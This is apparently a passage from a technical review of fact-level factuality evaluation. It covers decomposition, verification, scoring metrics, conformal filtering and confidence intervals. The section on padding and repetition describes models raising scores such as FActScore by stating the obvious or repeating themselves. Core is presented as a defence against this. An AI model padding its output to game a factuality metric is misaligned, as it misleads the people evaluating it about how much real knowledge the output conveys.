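Hu and colleagues read cases in which the unsplit verdict was right and the split one was wrong. They found errors of four kinds, which were missing context, ambiguous wording, splitting too far, and changed meaning. FActScore's prompt most often split too far, while VeriScore's tended to leave things out. For example, one text ends with the claim that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, will depend on its performance in combat and on the needs of the Russian military. FActScore's prompt produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits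 what the factor affects, and VeriScore's prompt dropped the original sentence.

Correcting such errors recovered much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o checked each split for the four kinds of error and gave feedback for a second attempt. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's prompt, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers. VeriScore's splits, which were better to begin with, gained only one point. Some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model, since GPT-4o mini made the original splits. Even so, bad splits evidently caused much of the harm in this experiment.

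### Short claims with the evidence supplied

Newer models have not changed the picture for short claims. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with unsplit checking on ClearFacts, the cleaned set of claims from *Verifying the Verifiers*. The same model did the splitting and the checking. The middle columns show macro F1, and the last two show how often each method was right about supported and unsupported claims:

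| Model | Whole claim | TriQua | Supported claims accepted (whole / TriQua) | Unsupported claims rejected (whole / TriQua) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.2% | 85.9% | 77.6% / 78.0% | 97.4% / 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 87.6% | 83.5% | 80.8% / 73.4% | 96.4% / 96.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 86.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% / 71.7% | 97.5% / 96.9% |
| GLM-5 | 83.7% | 81.9% | 72.9% / 70.9% | 97.8% / 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.2% | 82.3% | 80.4% / 72.7% | 93.8% / 94.7% |

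Checking claims without splitting them gave better results with all five models, though the 0.3-point difference for the largest Qwen is too small to matter. It also outperformed VeriScore and RefChecker with every model. Where the gap is widest, TriQua rejected about as many unsupported claims as the unsplit check but accepted seven or eight percentage points fewer supported ones. Compounding would produce this pattern, because one over-strict verdict is enough to reject a supported claim.

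The largest Qwen model is an exception to the rule that strong verifiers lose the most from splitting. It also did the splitting, so it may have made fewer bad splits than the smaller Qwen models.

Splitting also has little room to help on ClearFacts. The claims average about 30 tokens and come with their evidence, so splitting cannot improve the search for evidence. The benchmark's labels may favour the unsplit method. Among the rejected claims that Liu and colleagues reviewed by hand, TriQua was marked wrong for flagging real flaws about as often as for being too strict. Removing the bad labels would therefore narrow its deficit but might not close it.

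### Evidence for each fact

Splitting probably helps only if each fact has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 facts with FActScore's method and corrected the results by hand. Annotators read news articles published within two days of each event, labelled every fact as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

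Qwen3 14B judged whether each rumour was true or false. In the split versions, it still gave a single verdict on the whole rumour, but its prompt listed the facts. Each fact was followed by either all of the rumour's evidence or only the sentences that annotators had marked for that fact. Some prompts also included the annotators' label for each fact.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Unsplit rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
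| Facts with repeated evidence | 0.581 |
| Facts with repeated evidence and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Facts with their own evidence | 0.549 |
| Facts with their own evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |

The best version of splitting beat not splitting by 0.0625, a statistically significant gain. But it relied on people to find the evidence and judge every fact correctly, which is most of a fact-checking system's job, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. Without those human judgments, splitting did slightly worse than not splitting, even with well-chosen evidence.

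Two other datasets had no hand-marked evidence, so Akhter and colleagues could only repeat all the evidence after each fact, without labels. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has 6 to 10 evidence sources per claim, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. They attribute such losses to poorly matched evidence, but repeating the evidence also made the prompts much longer, and the repetition itself may have confused the model.

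They then replaced the annotators' labels for the facts with Qwen's predictions. F1 was 0.596 with each fact's own evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set than the others, so the comparison with the 0.564 without splitting is rough, but wrong labels seem to do much less harm when each fact is paired with its own evidence.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier should say "unverified" when in doubt. They tried a second labeller, a graph neural network trained on the tweets and articles, which was worse than Qwen at labelling facts (a macro F1 of 46% against 57%). It labelled 35% of facts "unverified", compared with Qwen's 16%. Using its labels and each fact's own evidence, F1 for whole rumours was 0.584, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. Caution is a plausible explanation, but the network's results varied too much between runs (a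 standard deviation of 0.12) to establish this. The network also found only 4% of the false facts, which would make it useless for catching errors.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

In all these experiments, the text under examination is the one that gets split. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, also tried splitting the text it is compared with. A judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. There were four versions of the instructions, each carried out in one call:

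- *Split the answer* into facts and look for each one in the reference.
- *Split the reference* into facts and look for each one in the answer.
- *Split both.*
- *Use a holistic rubric*, which lists criteria such as correctness and completeness and tells the judge not to split anything.

Suppose the reference says that 61 patients reported fewer attacks and 18 withdrew, and the answer mentions only the 61. Splitting the answer gives one fact, which the reference supports, so the list doesn't show that the withdrawals were left out. If the reference is split instead, it gives two facts, and the judge can see that the answer lacks one of them.

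Each dataset had 200 questions with two answers each. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. For ASQA, whose questions have several valid answers, and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the other contained only the first half of the expected content and counted as partially supported. For TruthfulQA, it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

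| Instructions | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Holistic rubric | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Split both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points across four judge models. Splitting the reference beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21.25 points across the three models tested with it. GPT-4.1 identified 87% of the incomplete answers when it split the reference but only 16% when it split the answer. Splitting both was worse than splitting the reference alone and used a third more tokens.

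The rubric's mention of completeness does not seem to fully explain the gap, which remained when Zhang added an explicit request for completeness to the instruction to split the answer. On a sample of 50 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with this version and 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric.

On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer worked better than the rubric for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two. A misconception contradicts the reference, so the judge has to find something wrong in the answer, and a list of the answer's facts helps with that.

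The ranking also depends on what counts as a good answer. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage. With the hand labels, splitting the answer moved ahead of the rubric for all three judges, and splitting the reference came last. For GPT-4.1, splitting the answer scored 54 out of 60, the rubric 53 and splitting the reference 51. Changing nine labels was therefore enough to reverse the order. But splitting the answer led the rubric by only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts, so this is not evidence that splitting the answer is better in general.

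A looser standard suits most checks of summaries. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so a method that flags every omission would reject nearly all of them. Similarly, when Zhang had two Claude models write fresh answers to ASQA questions, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. The poor ASQA results are therefore a reason to measure completeness separately, but they provide little evidence about whether splitting helps find unsupported facts.

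### Putting the whole claim back

If splitting harms verdicts by removing context, rechecking the whole claim might repair them. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) starts with a rigid split, in which a model looks for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how. The model can take evidence for each question from a different document, even if the documents describe different events. For the claim that Ruiz presented her results in Madrid in May, one article might place Ruiz in Madrid in March and another might mention a conference there in May. The model would then find support for every part of the claim, although neither article shows that Ruiz presented her results in Madrid in May.

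They tested two repairs:

1. After filling the slots and reaching a verdict, the model looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the whole claim. If it finds one, it changes the verdict to match.
2. The model splits the claim into ordinary atomic facts, and then judges each fact again with the whole claim in view. The claim passes only if every fact does.

The experiments used three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: short Wikipedia claims (FEVER), scientific claims (SciFact), and two sets with evidence from several retrieved documents. The worst case was Gemma 2 on FEVER, where slots reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. The first repair raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten model-dataset combinations where slots lowered accuracy, this repair recovered 53.2% of the loss.

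Averaging their results over all twelve combinations gives a clearer view of the options:

| Method | Accuracy | Accepted claims whose cited evidence entails them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Slots | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| Slots, then the whole claim | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| Atomic facts | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Atomic facts, whole claim in view | 75.7% | 60.1% |

Atomic facts avoided most of the damage, probably because a short claim yields only one or two of them and the model has no empty slots to fill. Compared with unsplit checking, they raised accuracy in six combinations and lowered it in the other six. The second repair, showing the verifier the whole claim, added two points on average. It also made the verifier accept more claims, which corrected some false alarms but let through some weakly supported ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations, a smaller share of the accepted claims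 had evidence that entailed them.

For claims about numbers, splitting each claim into yes-or-no questions made little difference or did slight harm. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QuanTemp, a set of real-world claims that contain figures or dates and are labelled true, false or conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about each claim ten times. When a majority vote decided the verdict, splitting raised macro F1 from 46.2% to 46.4%. When a trained model chose the best line of reasoning, splitting lowered macro F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%.

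Chungkham and colleagues blame questions about side issues, which led the model away from the central figure. They also suggest that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, so splitting has little to add. With splitting, F1 on conflicting claims, in which some parts are right and others wrong, fell from 40.3% to 35.2% with the trained model and from 35.1% to 32.3% with majority voting. This is the most surprising result, because splitting ought to help most with these claims. The paper reports this comparison for only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

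### Which conditions reconcile the results

Splitting helps more when the verifier struggles with the whole text, which explains much of the disagreement. HallDetect's small classifier struggled with entire articles and summaries, so smaller pieces could help it a lot. A large model that reads a 30-token claim next to its evidence has little to gain from splitting, and the extra verdicts mainly add false alarms.

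Evidence matters too, but searching separately for each fact is not enough. Hu and colleagues did that, and MiniCheck still got worse on Wikipedia claims. The gain in Akhter and colleagues' experiment came from sentences that people had picked, together with correct labels. In *CLATTER*, requiring the model to find the evidence for each part itself also seemed to matter more than the splitting.

The mix of correct and incorrect texts in a test can also determine whether splitting improves accuracy. The five-fact verifier described earlier is right about 77% of correct texts and 96% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy would be 90% on a test in which two thirds of the texts are incorrect, but 84% if two thirds were correct. An unsplit verifier that is right 87% of the time on both kinds would be less accurate than the five-fact verifier on the first test and more accurate on the second. A summary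 with dozens of facts may well contain at least one error, so a tester should compare methods on texts with a realistic number of errors.

Not every result fits this pattern. Splitting claims into atomic facts raised Gemma 2's accuracy on FEVER from 88.7% to 93.3%, even though the claims are short, the evidence was supplied and the model already did well without splitting. No single experiment with current models has varied text length, verifier strength and evidence quality together.

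### Finding the error

A reviewer who learns only that the Ruiz summary is "unsupported" still has to check all of it. A list of verdicts that marks only fact 5 as unsupported saves most of that work, even if the overall verdict is no more accurate.

In Dey and Collomosse's experiments, checking whole claims and checking atomic facts were equally accurate on average, at about 74%. But when the model accepted a whole claim, the passage it cited entailed the claim only 44% of the time, compared with 65% for atomic facts, and atomic facts did better in all twelve combinations. Better citations make verdicts easier to check, even when accuracy is the same. Atomic facts may have had better citations partly because a model that checks several facts can cite several passages. The 44% and 65% figures are probably too low, because the entailment model that judged the passages misses some valid support.

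Identifying the exact error is harder than getting the overall verdict right. If one of five facts is unsupported and the verifier judges each fact correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the correct verdict on the whole text 96% of the time. It flags the unsupported fact and no other only 77% of the time.

A system can check a text fact by fact and also judge it as a whole, which adds only one model call. A reviewer can be somewhat more confident when the two verdicts agree and can look for errors where they disagree, as with the flawed claims that TriQua caught in ClearFacts.

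## Turning verdicts on facts into a score

FActScore, the metric that most later ones build on, is the share of a text's facts that the source supports. For a text *y*,

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *y* that the source supports) / (number of facts in *y*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers, excluding any it declines. The source supports four of the five facts in the Ruiz summary, so the summary scores 80%.

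Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.
2. All facts are equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because this pairing roughly meets all three assumptions, but the first did not always hold. They re-read 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that five were subjective statements and three were annotation errors.

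### The 2023 study

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems to write a biography of each. One group of freelancers corrected the list of facts from each biography, and another labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Checking a biography cost about $4. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled the same facts, and the last row shows how often they agreed.

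| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The scores describe systems from early 2023 and are now only of historical interest. An average can also hide large differences, since ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for those mentioned least.

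PerplexityAI's score depends heavily on how irrelevant facts are counted. These facts, which it often copied from its search results, made up about a sixth of its total, and FActScore counts them as failures. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to roughly 85%. SAFE, which replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, leaves them out. Other metrics drop the assumption that all facts are equally important, or penalize omissions.

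### One set of verdicts, several scores

The way a text is split also changes its score:

| Facts extracted from the Ruiz summary | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Facts 4 and 5 merged into "18 patients withdrew because of cough" | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The original five, plus "Ana Ruiz exists" and "The trial had patients" | 6 of 7 | 86% |

The summary and its one error are the same in each row. Splitters differ widely in how many facts they find in the same text, so two systems' scores are comparable only if the same splitter, with the same prompt, processed both systems' outputs.

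The overall score for several texts also depends on how their results are combined. Suppose a second summary has 20 facts, of which 10 are supported. The average of the two summaries' scores is (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%, but if all the facts are pooled, 14 of 25 are supported, or 56%. FActScore uses the first method, which gives a short text as much influence as a long one.

A third choice concerns facts that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper about training small language models on synthetic text, scores descriptions of 500 Wikipedia subjects in two ways. One score ignores such inconclusive facts and the other counts them as failures:

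| Model | Inconclusive facts ignored | Inconclusive facts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 81.7% | 46.3% |

Baguettotron-MoE, the paper's own model, matches the other models on the first score and beats them by eight points on the second. The stricter score suits a summary checked against its source, because a summary should not add facts that the source doesn't mention.

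Refusals can inflate a score as well. In a further test on 600 subjects outside its training material, Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer 67% of the time. The splitter still extracted facts from these refusals, many of them about the model's own lack of knowledge. With inconclusive facts excluded, 87% of the facts from refusals passed, compared with 62% of those from real answers. Pooling them would have given a score of 77%. FActScore avoids this by leaving out refusals, but this works only if a program recognises them reliably.

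### Padding and repetition

A model can raise its score by stating the obvious or repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can easily score above 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. This matters in practice because developers also train models to score well on such metrics.

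Core is a filter that goes between the splitter and the verifier. It gives each fact *c* a weight for how informative it is:

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | *H*),

where *H* is a set of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". If *H* makes a fact 90% likely, its weight is 0.1 (with natural logarithms). If *H* makes it 1% likely, its weight is 4.6. The filter then selects the set of facts with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions:

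- No selected fact may entail another.
- A minimum share of the selected facts must follow from the sentences they came from.

In the Ruiz example, fact 5 (the reason for the withdrawals) entails fact 4 (their number), so Core can keep only one of them. It keeps fact 5, which is more informative. For the same reason, it keeps "Ana Ruiz led the trial" over "Ana Ruiz exists", and "The trial had 120 patients" over "The trial had patients". All three ways of splitting the summary now give three supported facts out of four, or 75%.

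The weights are essential here. If all facts had equal weight, Core could just as well keep fact 4 instead of fact 5, which would remove the summary's only error and give it a score of 100%.

Core also discourages hedged guesses. A model asked how a coin landed could answer "heads and tails" and get half a point if the splitter separates the two. Core selects the combined claim instead when its probability is lower than the product of its parts' probabilities. The combined claim is false, so the model gets no points.

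Jiang and colleagues tested Core by adding obvious or repeated statements to biographies. The additions could raise a biography's ordinary score above that of the clean version, but not its score calculated with Core. The test shows that Core resists this kind of manipulation, but not that its scores are more accurate, because the researchers did not compare them with human ratings. Filtering is risky when every claim matters. Kartáč and colleagues decided against it for veterinary advice, where a filter might remove a dangerous claim before anyone checks it.

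### Omissions

None of these scores penalises a text for what it leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They also found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37. They therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

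SAFE's developers combined accuracy and length in one measure, F1@K. The user chooses a target number of supported facts, *K*. If a text has *S* supported and *N* unsupported facts, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1),

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If *S* is 0, the score is 0. With *K* = 8, the Ruiz summary has a precision of 4/5 = 0.8 and a recall of 4/8 = 0.5, so its F1@K is about 0.62.

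The choice of *K* can decide which of two texts is better. Compare the Ruiz summary with a longer one that has 10 supported and 6 unsupported facts:

| | *K* = 4 | *K* = 8 | *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz summary (4 supported, 1 unsupported) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Longer summary (10 supported, 6 unsupported) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The Ruiz summary wins if four facts are enough and loses if the reader wants eight. Padding also raises F1@K more than it raises precision. Adding the two trivial facts to the Ruiz summary raises its precision from 0.80 to 0.86 and its F1@8 from 0.62 to 0.80.

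A single *K* for all questions is hard to defend. When *K* = 8, a complete answer to a question that needs only three facts has a recall of 3/8, while an answer that gives only eight of the fifty facts another question needs has a recall of 1. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism but says that coverage is overestimated for simple questions, which does not follow from the formula.

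Their alternative is to compare each answer with a list of *reference facts* for that question. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the answer contains. They built lists for 1,096 questions. For 649 of them, four language models each wrote an answer, and the list consists of all the extracted facts that a web search confirmed. The other 447 questions come from moderated Reddit forums, and their lists consist of facts from highly rated human answers. Twelve models then answered the questions, and those with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall.

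Reference facts suit the question better than a fixed *K*, but they also have biases. A correct fact that none of the reference answers mentions doesn't count toward recall. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the four models that wrote reference answers, was also one of the twelve models tested, which may have given it an advantage. The lists also average more than 60 facts per response, so a short, sensible answer will always have low recall. The older pyramid method handled this better by giving more weight to content that several people had included.

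A list of reference facts also depends on good extraction. In the VeriFact paper, people checked 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had taken from model answers and found 13% incomplete. About half of those were missing a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact left out the condition. VeriFact uses three models to look for such gaps and then repairs the facts they flag. This reduced incomplete facts by 19% compared with the best rival method.

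Recall is useful for summaries only if the reference contains just what the summary should include. The same is true when judging an answer by splitting the reference into facts.

### Partial credit

TriQua, the system that attaches qualifiers to triples, gives partial credit when only one detail of a fact is wrong. Its TriQuaScore counts each triple as one unit and each qualifier as another:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units.

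The two-sentence text about France has four units: the country's location, its population, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the text scores 3/4. VeriScore extracts two sentences from the same text, so this error would give a score of 1/2.

Repeated units count only once. TriQua may extract two facts from a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies at Corinthians, both with "played for Corinthians" as a qualifier. Without this rule, an error about the club would count twice.

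Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human labels for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. They repeated the test with five language models as splitter and verifier:

| Score | Correlation with human scores (Pearson) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQuaScore | 0.89–0.91 | 7.9–8.5 points |
| TriQua, without partial credit | 0.88–0.90 | 9.2–10.1 points |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 8.7–9.0 points |
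| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 8.5–10.1 points |

Partial credit helped with every model, but only by one or two points. All the methods rank biographies about equally well, and their scores for a single biography are typically off by about eight points or more. The comparison may also favour TriQuaScore, because the human scores come from finely split facts and TriQuaScore counts similarly small pieces.

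Partial credit can be too generous. If the population figure for France were incorrect and the verifier marked only that figure as wrong, the text would still earn points for the year and the exclusion, which are useless without a correct figure.

### Weighting facts by harm

In medicine, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication year. VetScore, the system that Kartáč and colleagues built for veterinary answers, has a language model rate each fact from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating is for the harm that would follow if the fact were wrong and a vet acted on it, regardless of whether it is wrong. The score is

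*S* = 1 − Σ *wⱼᵖ*(1 − *vⱼ*) / Σ *wⱼᵖ*,

where *wⱼ* is the harm rating of fact *j* and *vⱼ* is 1 if the cited excerpts support it and 0 if they do not. The exponent *p* is 2.426. With this value, facts rated 5 carry half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

Suppose the five Ruiz facts are rated 1 for the trial's leader, 2 for its size, 4 for the number who improved, 4 for the number who withdrew and 3 for the reason. The error about the reason then lowers the score by 18 points, to 82%. An error about the leader's name would have lowered it by about one point, and an error about the number who improved by 37.

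Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary experts, from students to experienced practitioners, judge each of 4,068 facts. The experts agreed less about harm (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47) than about support (0.62). The researchers used the same formula to score the experts' judgements and compared the results with the automatic scores. With the best judge model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the correlation per passage was 0.78 with harm weights and 0.79 without them, so the weights made no useful difference.

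The likely reason is that the formula divides by the total harm in the passage. A passage with five doses and a passage with five publication years both score 80% if one fact in each is unsupported. VetScore also has an absolute version, Σ *wⱼᵖ*(1 − *vⱼ*), which does not divide and therefore distinguishes the two. In this version, the weights raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. Without them, a system flagging passages with an unsupported high-risk fact raised considerably more false alarms. Harm ratings thus seem more useful for deciding what a person should check first than for grading a whole answer.

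Asking a model for a harm-weighted score in a single step worked much worse, with a best correlation of 0.49, so the separate verdicts on each fact are worth having.

### Filtering facts to reach a target

Instead of grading a text, a system can delete its doubtful facts. *Conformal filtering* chooses how many to delete so that a stated share of the filtered answers, such as 90%, contains no unsupported fact. It works in five steps:

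1. A person or a model labels the facts in *n* earlier answers as supported or unsupported.
2. A program gives every fact a confidence score without looking at the labels.
3. For each earlier answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes all unsupported facts.
4. It sorts these *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of failures.
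5. In each new answer, it deletes every fact that scores below this cut-off.

Suppose an earlier answer has two supported facts, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and an unsupported one scored 0.7. Its cut-off has to be just above 0.7 to remove the unsupported fact, and this also removes the supported fact scored 0.6.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the new questions are *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. Even then, it holds on average over many answers, not for any particular kind of question.

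Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search several times before answering. They used two small models and 60 questions from each of three datasets, setting the cut-off on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The share of answers free of unsupported facts was 56% to 76% before filtering and 96% to 97% after filtering with a 95% target.

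The method achieved this mostly by deleting. At the 95% target, it kept between 4% and 31% of the facts, and between 49% and 90% of the answers ended up empty. An empty answer counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported fact. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Facts kept | Answers not empty | Fully supported, among answers not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
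| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

A stricter target produced more reliable answers on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it mainly reduced the number of answers, and more than a quarter of the remaining ones still contained an unsupported fact.

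The confidence score is probably part of the problem, because it measures how close a fact is in meaning to a retrieved document and how close that document is to the question. "The 18 patients withdrew because of cough" is very close in meaning to the Ruiz source, so it would score well despite being wrong. The small number of earlier answers also matters, because with 30 answers and a 95% target, the rule selects position 30, and the strictest cut-off applies to everything.

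The model that wrote the answers also produced the labels. It could consult the retrieved evidence and a reference answer, but any labelling mistake would weaken the guarantee.

Exchangeability often fails in practice too, for example when users start asking about a new subject. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that current versions of the method break down when the questions change or when the retrieved text contains distracting material. It also reports that small entailment models gave better confidence scores than large language models did, while using much less computing power. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found the same trade-off with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in a system that decides when to stop searching.

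### Margins of error

A score based on a thousand facts sounds precise, but facts from one document tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two people, for instance, will get many details of a biography wrong. A rough correction multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of facts per document and ρ is the correlation between facts in the same document. Suppose 50 summaries have 20 facts each, and 80% of the facts are supported. If all 1,000 facts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 2.5 percentage points. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large and the margin is 5.4 points. The 1,000 facts are then worth about as much as 208 independent ones.

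A *cluster bootstrap* takes this into account without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 50 documents at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the facts from each document it draws. It calculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *It's All Training* uses this method with 10,000 repetitions, drawing whole Wikipedia subjects instead of single facts. To compare two models, it uses the difference between their scores on each subject, so that subjects that are hard for both don't add noise to the comparison.

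More documents reduce random error but not a verifier's bias. Min and colleagues compared two automatic verifiers with their human labels:

| FActScore according to | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved passages and a second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

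As a verifier, ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were wrong approvals, which inflated its scores. The Llama model's wrong approvals and wrong rejections mostly cancelled out on the first two systems. A score close to the human one therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would give every system a score of about 50%, only eight points from the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

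### How far scoring methods agree

Different scoring methods seem to agree on large differences and disagree on small ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) applied FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and the newer FaStFact to the same summaries. The 11,499 source texts were Chinese novels, science papers, news, recorded talks and EU laws. Each had one summary by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

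All four methods gave the human summaries higher scores on average than the models' summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lead over each of the five models was statistically significant with every method. But no model scored highest of the five with all four methods, so which model looks most accurate can depend on the method.

The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because GPT-5.4 did the splitting and checking for all four methods. A bias in its verdicts would affect every score. However, people who rated a sample of the summaries also found the human-written ones more faithful.

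The choice of evidence had a larger effect. In the main test, the verifier could use both the source and the web. When it could use only the source, the human summaries still led on four of the five datasets, but on the science papers the order reversed:

| Dataset | Human summaries | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.84 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Science papers | 0.69 | 0.72–0.75 |
| News | 0.82 | 0.74–0.76 |
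| Recorded talks | 0.80 | 0.72–0.75 |
| EU laws | 0.85 | 0.78–0.80 |

The human summaries of the science papers were news articles for a general audience. Writers of such articles often add background that is true but not in the paper, and a check against the source alone marks these additions as unsupported.
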